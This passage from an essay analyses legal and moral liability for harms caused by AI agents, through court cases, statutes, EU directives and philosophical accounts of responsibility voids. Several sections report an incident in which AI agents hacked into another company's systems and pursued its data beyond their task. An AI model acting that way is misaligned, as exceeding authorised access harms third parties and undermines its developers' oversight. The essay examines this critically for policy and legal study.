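Rivers rejected premise 30 because a program is not someone else. That did not by itself make Air Canada liable, since Moffatt still had to show that the company had been careless and that relying on the chatbot had cost money. A company that can't blame the AI can often use the same facts to argue that it did not intend the harm or could not have foreseen it. The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy because one company ran one chatbot that gave one customer a wrong answer.

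### What California forbids defendants to argue

California has put Rivers's answer into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute creates no new liability, so the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other legal wrong. Defendants can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

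Suppose the retailer sued Z in California over the £40,000 deposit. Z could still make most of its arguments.

| Z's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| Our agent decided to pay, so we aren't responsible | No |
| The fraudster would have got the money even if we had checked | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have expected this kind of fraud | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
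| Y should have checked the supplier | Yes, as evidence of Y's fault |
| The retailer accepted our £50,000 limit | Yes, as evidence of the retailer's fault |

The third argument is weak here because fraud by fake suppliers is familiar, but in other cases it will be the most important one. AB 316 prevents a developer from using Matthias's conclusion that nobody is responsible for a learning machine. The developer can still use Matthias's reason for it and try to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen what the machine did.

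This defense should become harder to make over time. The guide on Mondaq points out that the standard of care will change as industry practices develop, so conduct that looks reasonable today may later count as negligent.

### A software company as an employer's agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a company that sells hiring software can be an agent in this sense.

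Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that the employers made the decisions. But American discrimination laws cover employers' agents as well as employers. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of deciding whom to reject.

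The agent in this theory is Workday, not its software, so there is a company that can pay. The theory also reverses the usual effect of autonomy on a company's defense. Air Canada's argument was stronger the more its chatbot acted by itself, whereas the more Workday's software decided, the more Workday looked like an agent rather than a seller of spreadsheet software.

Lin had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true, and she did not find that Workday had discriminated against anyone. Her reasoning also depends on statutes that mention agents. It may help other job applicants, but it would do little to help the retailer against Z.

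### Who visited Amazon's shop?

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not allow this. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* adds that Perplexity decided not to send the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

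Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court found in March 2026 that Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the assistant, even if its customers had. The court temporarily banned the assistant from Amazon's site.

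A federal appeal court cancelled the ban on 4 August. Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed its computers. The judges thought it probably could not, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Only the browser did, and it ran on the user's own computer. So the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The assistant could not have been the one accessing them because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the opinion, quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals.

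Perplexity won this appeal because the court thought its customers had acted, not because it thought the AI had acted on its own. That reasoning is much less useful to a company whose agents run on its own servers with no customer involved.

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the two hacking laws. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for other wrongs, such as negligence.

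Even within those limits, the result is odd, because Perplexity would design the same assistant and send it the same instructions whichever computer passed them on. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. But the location of the browser is a poor way to decide who should answer for what the assistant does, even if it may be a sensible way to decide who "accessed" a computer under an anti-hacking law. A software trade association that supported Amazon's request for a rehearing made a related complaint, saying the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is answerable, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

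The court turned Amazon down again on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of 21 September that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, and telling customers who used it that unauthorised agents broke the conditions they had agreed to. On 1 December, a judge dismissed some of Amazon's claims against Perplexity but allowed those about iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). If the assistant works differently on those devices, the answer to who accessed Amazon's computers could also differ.

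This turn to contract law could expose shoppers to liability. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for customers. A shopper who asks the assistant for a kettle probably hasn't read those terms and can't see what it sends to Amazon, while Perplexity knows both. If Amazon could recover only from the shopper, she would become a moral crumple zone.

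### Hacking without a hacker

No customer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI, unlike its agents, can be a defendant, but there is no evidence that anyone there intended the break-in. American hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing, as the law firm Dickinson Wright points out in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

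Courts usually decide what a company intended or knew by looking at its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeal court went further and combined what different employees of a bank knew. A court that did this with OpenAI could combine what one team saw in May with what another saw in June. But no amount of combined knowledge would show that OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face.

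Sometimes only the person nearest to the accident bears criminal liability. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the back-up driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while Uber faced no criminal charges.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an AI's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. A court would treat the AI's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for people's care. It would then map how people and programs had influenced each other and divide the blame among the people. Safety features are good evidence, because somebody chose whether to include them. An AI's goals are much weaker evidence of what anyone wanted. OpenAI's agents persistently pursued Hugging Face's data, though nobody had asked them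 to. A court that treated the agents' goal as OpenAI's intention would punish the company for an intentional break-in when the evidence points to carelessness.

Laws that don't require intent, such as negligence law, are simpler to use. Even a negligence claim could be difficult for Hugging Face, because many courts restrict these claims when the losses are purely financial.

People have already sued OpenAI over its agents and products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's hacking and unfair competition laws, according to Dickinson Wright. OpenAI has responded by pointing to its technical report, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These claims are about its own conduct, not whether its agents acted independently. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive,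 Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill intended to make such cases easier to win. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives its main terms.

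- **Operators.** The federal hacking law would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
- **Developers.** They would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not implement reasonable safeguards.
- **Enforcement.** Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

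A program can't be reckless in the legal sense, so the rule for operators makes sense only if it refers to their own recklessness. Hawley seems to mean this. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as wanting to make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

The rule for developers would have suited the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it. The court case would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable, given the shared credential, the missing monitor and the decision to restart the test. Those are better issues to argue over than whether anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help a retailer whose agent paid a fraudster.

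The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November, and its prospects look poor. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that a Senate hearing on 30 September closed without agreement on what to do next. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Bills that haven't passed will also lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

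The same deadline applies to the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced in 2025 with Dick Durbin, a Democrat. It would let people sue AI developers as they can sue the makers of other defective products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. American courts may allow some of these suits even if the bill doesn't pass. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed.

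### The European Union

For people who suffer physical harm, European law now goes further than California's. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states had to adopt it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, and a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

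In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This is close to a direct reply to Matthias, because it means the manufacturer cannot use the product's unpredictability as an excuse.

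Suppose the robot that wrenched Tom's shoulders was new and his care home was in France. Tom would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. He could ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose evidence. If the robot's complexity still made a defect too hard to prove, the court could presume one once he had shown that it was likely. If the makers of the robot and of one of its components were both liable, he could recover full compensation from either. No contract could take away these rights.

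The manufacturer would keep one defence that resembles Matthias's argument. It could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Proving that its own engineers lacked that knowledge would not be enough.

The directive would not help the retailer, a company that lost £40,000 to a fraudster. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally.

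A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the retailer. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims like the retailer's therefore depend on contracts and each country's negligence law.

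The EU's AI Act is mostly about safety duties, not compensation. Its Article 25 determines who has those duties when several companies supply a high-risk system, such as one for hiring staff. The main duties normally fall on the provider, the company that developed the system or had it developed. But a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or starts using another kind of system for a high-risk purpose. An employer that used a general-purpose agent to reject job applicants could therefore acquire a provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to cooperate and share information. Companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on what information and access the provider needs.

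This is sensible because it bases responsibility on what a company does rather than what it calls itself. But the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, and the agents in the cardboard purchase would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

### Agents that choose other agents

X's engineers knew that their agent would rely on Y's. Suppose instead that X's agent had found Y's agent in a public directory that night, and Y's had found Z's the same way. Nobody at X would have heard of Y or Z.

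Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that existing law is badly prepared for this. She describes almost the same chain of three companies and says that no human chose the combination of agents. She thinks this creates problems for the rules on component parts, employers and joint wrongdoers.

Under American product liability law, the company that assembles a product is responsible for the finished product, while the maker of a part that isn't defective usually isn't. Srinivasan doubts whether X is an assembler when it never specified the parts and its agent put them together by itself. But X's engineers decided that their agent could use any agent in the directory. A restaurant that lets its chef buy mushrooms from strangers can't excuse a poisoning by saying that the manager never chose this particular stranger. X could have limited its agent to other agents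 that somebody had checked. It would have a better excuse if the directory's owner had promised that every agent in it was safe.

The same problem will arise under European law. Under the Product Liability Directive, the maker of a product can be liable for a defective component if it authorised someone to connect that component to the product. Courts will have to decide whether permission to use any agent in a directory counts as authorising each one. Article 25 of the AI Act requires written agreements with suppliers of components, but a company can't negotiate one with a supplier that its agent finds when no staff are working. At most, the directory's operator could require everyone listed in it to accept the same terms.

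Employers can be liable for their employees' wrongs without having authorised the specific actions. A delivery company, for example, is liable when its driver runs a red light, even if it forbade that. Srinivasan therefore asks for too much in requiring a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, a requirement Srinivasan says isn't met when agents delegate across companies, because the chain of authority breaks. The more serious obstacle to holding X liable is that Y and Z are more like independent contractors than employees of X, and people are usually not liable for their contractors' wrongs. But they can be liable for choosing a contractor carelessly, and letting a program choose without any checks may well be careless.

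When several wrongdoers cause a single harm, a court may want to know what each contributed. Srinivasan thinks this will often be almost impossible, because most systems don't record what passes from one agent to the next. A claimant may not even be able to find out which companies were involved. Under the wording of AB 316, none of these companies may blame the AI, because all of them developed or used one, though Srinivasan complains that the statute does not specify which of several companies it covers. The statute also has no rule for dividing the loss among companies that blame each other.

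She proposes that regulators require a record of every handover between agents, including each agent's instructions, output and developer. Agents would also need a standard form of identity, because the record is useless if nobody knows whose agents are in it. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a similar proposal in a US House bill, which would have the government's standards institute write identification standards for agents within a year of the bill becoming law. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Voluntary standards may not be enough, since a developer whose agent is unwelcome has a reason not to identify it, and Amazon accuses Meta of not identifying Muse.

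Finally, Srinivasan suggests that legislators decide in advance how to allocate liability between companies. One of her options is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. X would then have to pay unless it could show, for example, that Y had lied about its checks. This would also encourage X to keep good records, since it would need them to defend itself. But the presumption would be unfair to a small developer whose agent relied on services from much larger companies, which might refuse to show it their records.

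### "Solely responsible"

Companies can try to divide the losses by contract without waiting for legislators. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake.

Such terms are partly reasonable. The customer decides what the agent is for and how much it can spend, while the developer may know nothing about the customer's business. A developer that charges a few pence per request can't sensibly insure a hospital against everything that might follow. But this doesn't justify making the customer pay for faults that only the developer could have found.

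If X, Y and Z all used terms like these, Y would not be liable to X, and neither X nor Z would be liable to the retailer. The retailer would bear the whole loss, although it had the least influence over the agents' design. X, Y and Z would each have less reason to add the missing check.

According to the guide on Mondaq, customers can require a vendor to compensate them for harm from an agent's unauthorised conduct. A supermarket chain might get such a promise, while a corner shop would probably have to accept the standard terms. Vendors can also be expected, according to the guide, to make human approval a condition of the contract. That is reasonable if the reviewer has time to check. If the customer's only reviewer is a clerk with 84 seconds for each payment, the condition gives the vendor an excuse not to pay without making anyone much safer.

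Even the strictest terms bind only the companies that accept them. If Z's agent emptied a stranger's bank account, the victim could sue Z regardless of what the retailer had signed. If their contract provided for it, Z might then ask the retailer for reimbursement. Mondaq's guide adds that courts may look critically at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the AI.

### Should an AI be a legal person?

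The argument attributed to Air Canada would have been stronger if its chatbot had been a legal person, meaning something that can own property, make contracts and be sued. No legal system currently treats an AI this way, and the US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws against doing so. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they cause, but the Commission did not propose this.

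The idea has parallels in law. A company is a legal person, although it has no mind apart from those of its staff. Roman law had a closer parallel, which Mukherjee and Chang describe. A slave was not a legal person but could run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was liable for the whole of any transaction he had ordered, but only up to the fund's value for one that was just part of running the fund.

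A similar arrangement for AI agents could solve some of the problems above. Someone harmed by an agent could sue it without finding everyone behind it or proving what any of them intended. A developer would know the most it could lose. Courts would also not have to pretend that some person had controlled an event that nobody could have foreseen.

The main objection is that an agent has only the money that people give it. Suppose Y's agent were a legal person with £1,000 in its account. The retailer could win its case, collect the £1,000 and still be £39,000 short, while Y kept the profits from earlier searches. Y could then close the agent and start another. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that electronic persons would be hard to hold to account and could help people to escape liability. Companies already let people escape some liability, but they have directors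 whom a court can question, fine or imprison. Fining an agent would deter its makers only if they lost the money themselves.

A legislature could answer much of the objection by requiring each agent to hold a large fund and keeping owners fully liable for anything they ordered or carelessly allowed. But it could just as easily require owners to insure their agents, and then the agents wouldn't need to be legal persons.

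Legal duties for AI agents raise a similar problem. A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) would have agents act with "a duty of loyalty to their user". As long as a program can't owe anyone a duty, a company has to owe it instead. If the agent acts disloyally, the user can then sue the company, which can explain the agent's design, change it and pay for the damage.

Others want AI to have legal rights because future systems might have interests. If they do, the law may one day have to protect them. But protecting an agent's interests would not require releasing its developer from liability, just as laws against cruelty to dogs don't release owners from paying for bites.

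## Can responsibility be divided among many agents without remainder?

If a court makes X, Y and Z share the retailer's loss, it can choose amounts that add up to exactly £40,000. Moral responsibility may be harder to divide. Some philosophers argue that a group can do something for which none of its members is responsible. A 2026 theorem is meant to show something similar about people and AI agents that keep reacting to each other. If either claim is right, people who trace every harm back to a responsible person are wrong in at least some cases.

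### A decision that nobody wanted

Suppose the retailer's three directors are deciding whether to let AI agents spend up to £50,000 without a person's approval. They agree that this is sensible only if the agents rarely make mistakes, Y checks suppliers properly, and the bank can recover money sent to the wrong place. They vote on each condition separately and will approve the plan if each gets a majority.

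| | Agents rarely make mistakes? | Y checks suppliers properly? | Bank can recover the money? | Approve the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Martin | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every director thinks the plan is a bad idea, and none has made a mistake in logic. But for each condition, two out of three directors think it is met, so the board approves the plan. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) describes the same pattern in a court where three judges must decide whether someone broke a contract. If the directors had voted on the plan itself, they would have rejected it unanimously. But the board could not then have explained its decision, because for each condition, a majority believed it was met.

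If the agents then pay a fraudster, it is hard to say which director is responsible for letting them spend the money. Pettit argued that in such cases perhaps no member is responsible, since each gave an honest opinion and opposed the result. He called this the problem of no hands, a variation on Thompson's problem of many hands. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, replied that he had concluded this too quickly.

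Braham and van Hees call an outcome a "responsibility void" if several people's actions produce it but none of them is responsible for it. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), they say that a person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met.

- **Agency.** The person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- **Causal contribution.** What the person did was a cause of the outcome, by the same test that Porter and colleagues use.
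- **Avoidance.** The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking her life does not meet the last condition. The directors meet all three. Each cast a vote needed for two of the majorities, and each could have made approval less likely by voting no on every condition.

Pettit could object that voting no on every condition would have meant lying about two of them. That is a serious objection for a judge, who has a duty to give her real view of each legal question. But a director can avoid lying by pointing out that the board is about to approve a plan all its members oppose, and asking for another vote. She would lose this opportunity if software counted the votes and immediately gave the agents access to the money, but then whoever set up the software would owe an explanation.

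### Voids outside committees

Braham and van Hees once thought responsibility voids were too rare to matter much. They now accept that their reasons are not very convincing outside committees. In one of their examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither could have made a choice more likely to bring them together, so neither is responsible for the failed meeting.

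This is a void only if we ignore what happened before the friends set off. They had forgotten to discuss the place, and either could have asked about it the day before. Similarly, nobody at X or Y could have cleared up the confusion over the word "verified" on the night of the payment, but their engineers could have done so months earlier.

Braham and van Hees also describe epistemic voids, which arise when everyone has a false but justified belief that rules out what actually happens. The cardboard purchase might have been a real void if the staff at X and Z had been justified in assuming that someone else had vetted the supplier. But Y had never promised to vet it, and nobody at X or Z had asked. A signed assurance from Y would have given the staff a much better excuse, although Y would then have been responsible for the false assurance.

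Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) prove in *The problem of no hands* that some voting procedures can produce responsibility voids even if members may vote dishonestly. In their example, three experts advise a government on a farming policy. The government will adopt the policy only if it creates no serious inequality among farmers and produces a surplus if and only if society needs one. All three experts report that the policy would create no inequality but produce a surplus that nobody needs, so the government rejects it.

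Suppose an expert had wanted to prevent this rejection. Saying there would be a surplus would help the policy if the other experts thought society needed one, and hurt it if they didn't. She didn't know what they would say, so no other vote would have been a safer way to get the policy adopted. The same is true of her colleagues, so by Duijf and Van De Putte's definition none of them is responsible for the rejection.

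The proof shows that voids are logically possible. In the standard discursive dilemma they can't arise if members may vote dishonestly, because a no vote never makes approval more likely. The farming example also depends on the experts knowing nothing about each other's votes. Companies that connect their agents can usually find out what the other companies' agents do, and if they choose not to, they are partly responsible for not knowing.

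Braham and van Hees prove more generally that, unless one person can force any outcome whatever the others do, a procedure can always lead either to a void or to what they call fragmentation, where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. They prefer fragmentation, and the cardboard purchase suggests why. Y's product team can answer for the lack of a proper check on suppliers, Z's managers for the payment rule, and X's executives for the fee. Dividing responsibility this way is close to Thompson's advice to describe the outcome more narrowly.

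The disadvantage is that people will argue about which feature mattered most, and so about who is more responsible. That is still much better for the retailer than everyone agreeing that nobody is responsible.

### Can the group be responsible?

Even if no director is responsible for the board's decision, perhaps the company is. Christian List and Pettit have argued that some organised groups are agents that can be responsible in their own right. According to List, anything fit to be held responsible must be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have access to the information it needs, and control its choices. A company can meet these conditions if it has suitable procedures for gathering information and making decisions.

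List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank after leaving Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry. But the law required an individual culprit, and nobody was found liable to an extent that seemed to match the harm. List thinks recognising the company itself as responsible could close such gaps between harm and liability.

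He is careful not to conclude that a group is always responsible when no individual is, however convenient that would be. If pedestrians happen to converge on a town centre and some get hurt in the crush, there may be no wrongdoing at all. The pedestrians have no shared procedure for making decisions, so they aren't an agent that could be responsible.

List's account fits OpenAI well. The company could have had a procedure for combining the warnings its teams saw separately, so it can be responsible for restarting the test even if none of its employees deserves much blame.

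The account is less helpful for the cardboard purchase. X, Y and Z are each group agents, but together they have no shared goals or decision-making procedures. They are more organised than a crowd of pedestrians because contracts connect them, but a contract between two companies doesn't create another group agent. Holding the group responsible can therefore fill a responsibility void within a company much more easily than one between companies.

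A company may also take blame that its managers deserve. List accepts that individuals can be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, authorising them, or designing the organisation that made them. He denies only that their responsibility must add up to the group's. A fine on the company can hurt employees and shareholders who had nothing to do with the harm, so investigators should still look for the individuals responsible.

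List suggests that powerful organisations in high-stakes fields should get a licence only if they can show they are organised well enough to be responsible. An AI developer might have to show who collects warnings about its agents and who can stop a test. A regulator could also ask companies to name someone to oversee the connections between their agents, which would give X, Y and Z the common overseer they lack.

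### Scores that do not add up to one

Suppose a board of 11 people votes unanimously to buy an unsafe agent. Each member can truthfully say that the board would have bought it without her vote. If people were responsible only when their own vote changed the result, none of the 11 would be responsible, although all of them wanted the agent.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), avoid this result by measuring how close each act came to being decisive. They count the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. If this number is k, the act's degree of responsibility is

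1/(k + 1)

In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, any member of the majority could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of the six scores 1. Anyone who voted against the winning side scores 0.

The scores add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and 6 in the close one. They don't have to add up to 1, because they aren't shares of a fixed total. Two people who planned a murder together can both be fully responsible for it, and the first is no less guilty once the second is found.

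Adding more people doesn't always reduce the score either. In a vote of 1001–0, each voter scores 1/501. But suppose companies X, Y and Z each check suppliers, and any one of them can stop a payment. If all three catch a fake supplier, each check scores 1/3 for stopping the payment, because the other two would have to fail before it became decisive. If all three miss it, each failure scores 1, because any one of them could have prevented the loss. A company that wants its reviewers to take their job seriously might therefore give each of them a veto instead of a vote.

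Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame also takes into account what a person knew. They imagine ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thought he had a one in ten chance of firing the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use what someone should have known. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing its side effects has a degree of blame of 0 based on her actual beliefs, but a high one based on what she would have known if she had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

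Chockler and Halpern's measure leaves out intentions and the other things a person could have done, so they say it does not measure moral responsibility. By their measure, Z's agent can score as highly as the managers who wrote its payment rule. The score also depends on how someone models the events. When two children throw rocks at a bottle, the child whose rock arrives first scores 1/2 in a simple model and can score 1 in a more detailed one. A company that could choose the model could therefore influence its own score.

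In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a definition of causation refined to take account of what is normal. Under this definition, the manager's ordinary request for a saving might count for less than an unusual lapse at Y. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility. That makes it useful for predicting people's judgements, but those judgements can be unfair. The students in Oexl's experiment, for example, punished someone who had no fair option.

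The total blame for a harm need not match the size of the harm. A small lapse can cause a disaster, and the person who made it doesn't become wicked because the damage was large. Some people still feel that the two should match. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) surveys cases such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, in which individuals are responsible but their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm. It seems too small only if we assume that blame must match harm. Compensation does have to match the damage, so if repairs cost £400 million, £1 million is not enough, however fairly a court has divided the blame.

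### A proof that some responsibility is left over

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, do require the shares to add up. They study loops in which people and AI agents influence each other. The original cardboard purchase is a chain, not a loop, so their theorem doesn't apply to it. But suppose the manager now accepts or rejects each supplier the agents propose. X's agent changes its instructions in response, Y's agent changes its search, and the manager sees new proposals. These three form a loop, and nobody planned the kind of supplier it settles on.

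Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a fair division of responsibility must satisfy four axioms.

33. A participant can have a share of the responsibility only if its actions affected the outcome (attributability).
34. A participant's share can't exceed the probability that it could have assigned to that kind of outcome, given what it knew and did (foreseeability).
35. At least one participant must have more than a trivial share (non-vacuity).
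36. The shares must add up to 1 (completeness).

They then give each AI agent an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is the product of two numbers. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of hers. If these are 0.8 and 0.875, the agent's autonomy score is 0.7.

Let A be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − A, because everyone's prediction depends on an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden from them. The foreseeability axiom then limits each participant's share of responsibility to 1 − A. The shares of n participants therefore add up to at most n(1 − A), which is less than 1 whenever A is greater than 1 − 1/n. Above that threshold, no division satisfies all the axioms.

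For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. The table shows what happens on either side of it.

| Lowest autonomy in the loop | Largest share for one participant | Largest total for all three | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 per cent | 120 per cent | None |
| 0.7 | 30 per cent | 90 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 0.8 | 20 per cent | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 1 | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 100 per cent |

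The human share of responsibility is smaller than the last column suggests, because Tibebu and Shemtaga let programs have shares too. At an autonomy of 0.7, the manager can have at most 30 per cent. The two agents can have 60 per cent between them, but they can't explain themselves or pay anyone. So if the theorem is sound, people inside the loop may be responsible for less than a third of what the loop does.

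### Does the proof work?

The limit on prediction is doubtful. The manager may know nothing about how the agents think and still know that nine out of ten of their recent proposals were shell companies. She could then estimate a probability of about 90 per cent that the next one will be too. Tibebu and Shemtaga include the overall probability of the outcome in the limit at one point in their proof, but they leave it out of the final formula. Without a reason for leaving it out, the limit doesn't follow. Matthias's argument about learning machines has a similar weakness, since people can often estimate how frequently a machine will fail without being able to explain any particular failure.

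Even if the limit were correct, the foreseeability axiom would be hard to accept. A driver who runs a red light at night may have only a one in a thousand chance of hitting someone, but if she does, she is responsible for more than a thousandth of the injury. Negligence law doesn't limit her share to the probability of an accident, as long as that kind of harm was foreseeable.

Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom partly by citing legal writing on proportional causation, which says that a defendant's liability should depend on the probability that the defendant caused the harm. That is different from the probability, beforehand, that the harm would happen. There may be no doubt afterwards that the driver caused the injury, however unlikely it was beforehand. Tibebu and Shemtaga also appeal to the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they can do. But the driver could have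 stopped at the light without being able to predict who would be crossing.

The axiom also implies, oddly, that a company could solve the problem of many hands by adding more people. If seven more people join the manager's loop, the threshold rises from about 0.67 to 0.9. A loop with an autonomy of 0.7 would then have no responsibility left over, even if the new people understood the agents no better than she did.

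The model leaves out the people who built the system. Tibebu and Shemtaga concentrate on outcomes that only participants in the loop can affect. They argue that every loop produces at least one such outcome, because an outsider's action doesn't change the rules by which the participants respond to each other. But X's engineers wrote some of those rules. If they had reduced the agents' autonomy from 0.7 to 0.6, the remaining 10 per cent would have disappeared by the theorem's arithmetic, so it is hard to see how they had no effect on the outcome. If the model included the engineers, and they could have foreseen the outcome with a probability of at least 10 per cent, they could take the remaining share.

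The completeness axiom is questionable too, since Chockler and Halpern's scores don't need to add up to 1. In defence of completeness, Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that courts can make each of several wrongdoers liable for all of a shared harm. But if three companies are each liable for everything, their liabilities add up to 300 per cent until they divide the compensation among themselves. This rule supports full compensation for victims, but it doesn't show that responsibility is a fixed quantity.

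Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the model is internally consistent. They didn't measure the autonomy of any real system. For their worked examples, they chose illustrative values of 0.175 for a hospital system and 0.621 for a trading system, both below the threshold. To get a case with 10 per cent left over, they raised the trading system's autonomy to 0.7.

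Tibebu and Shemtaga say that autonomy and layout are design decisions. An organisation that needs to hold individuals responsible can give its agents less freedom, or stop them from adapting to a reviewer's answers during the review. They also say that audits and transparency can't close the responsibility gap if autonomy stays the same. But by their definition, transparency that helps a supervisor understand what an agent believes reduces the agent's autonomy, so that kind of transparency can close the gap.

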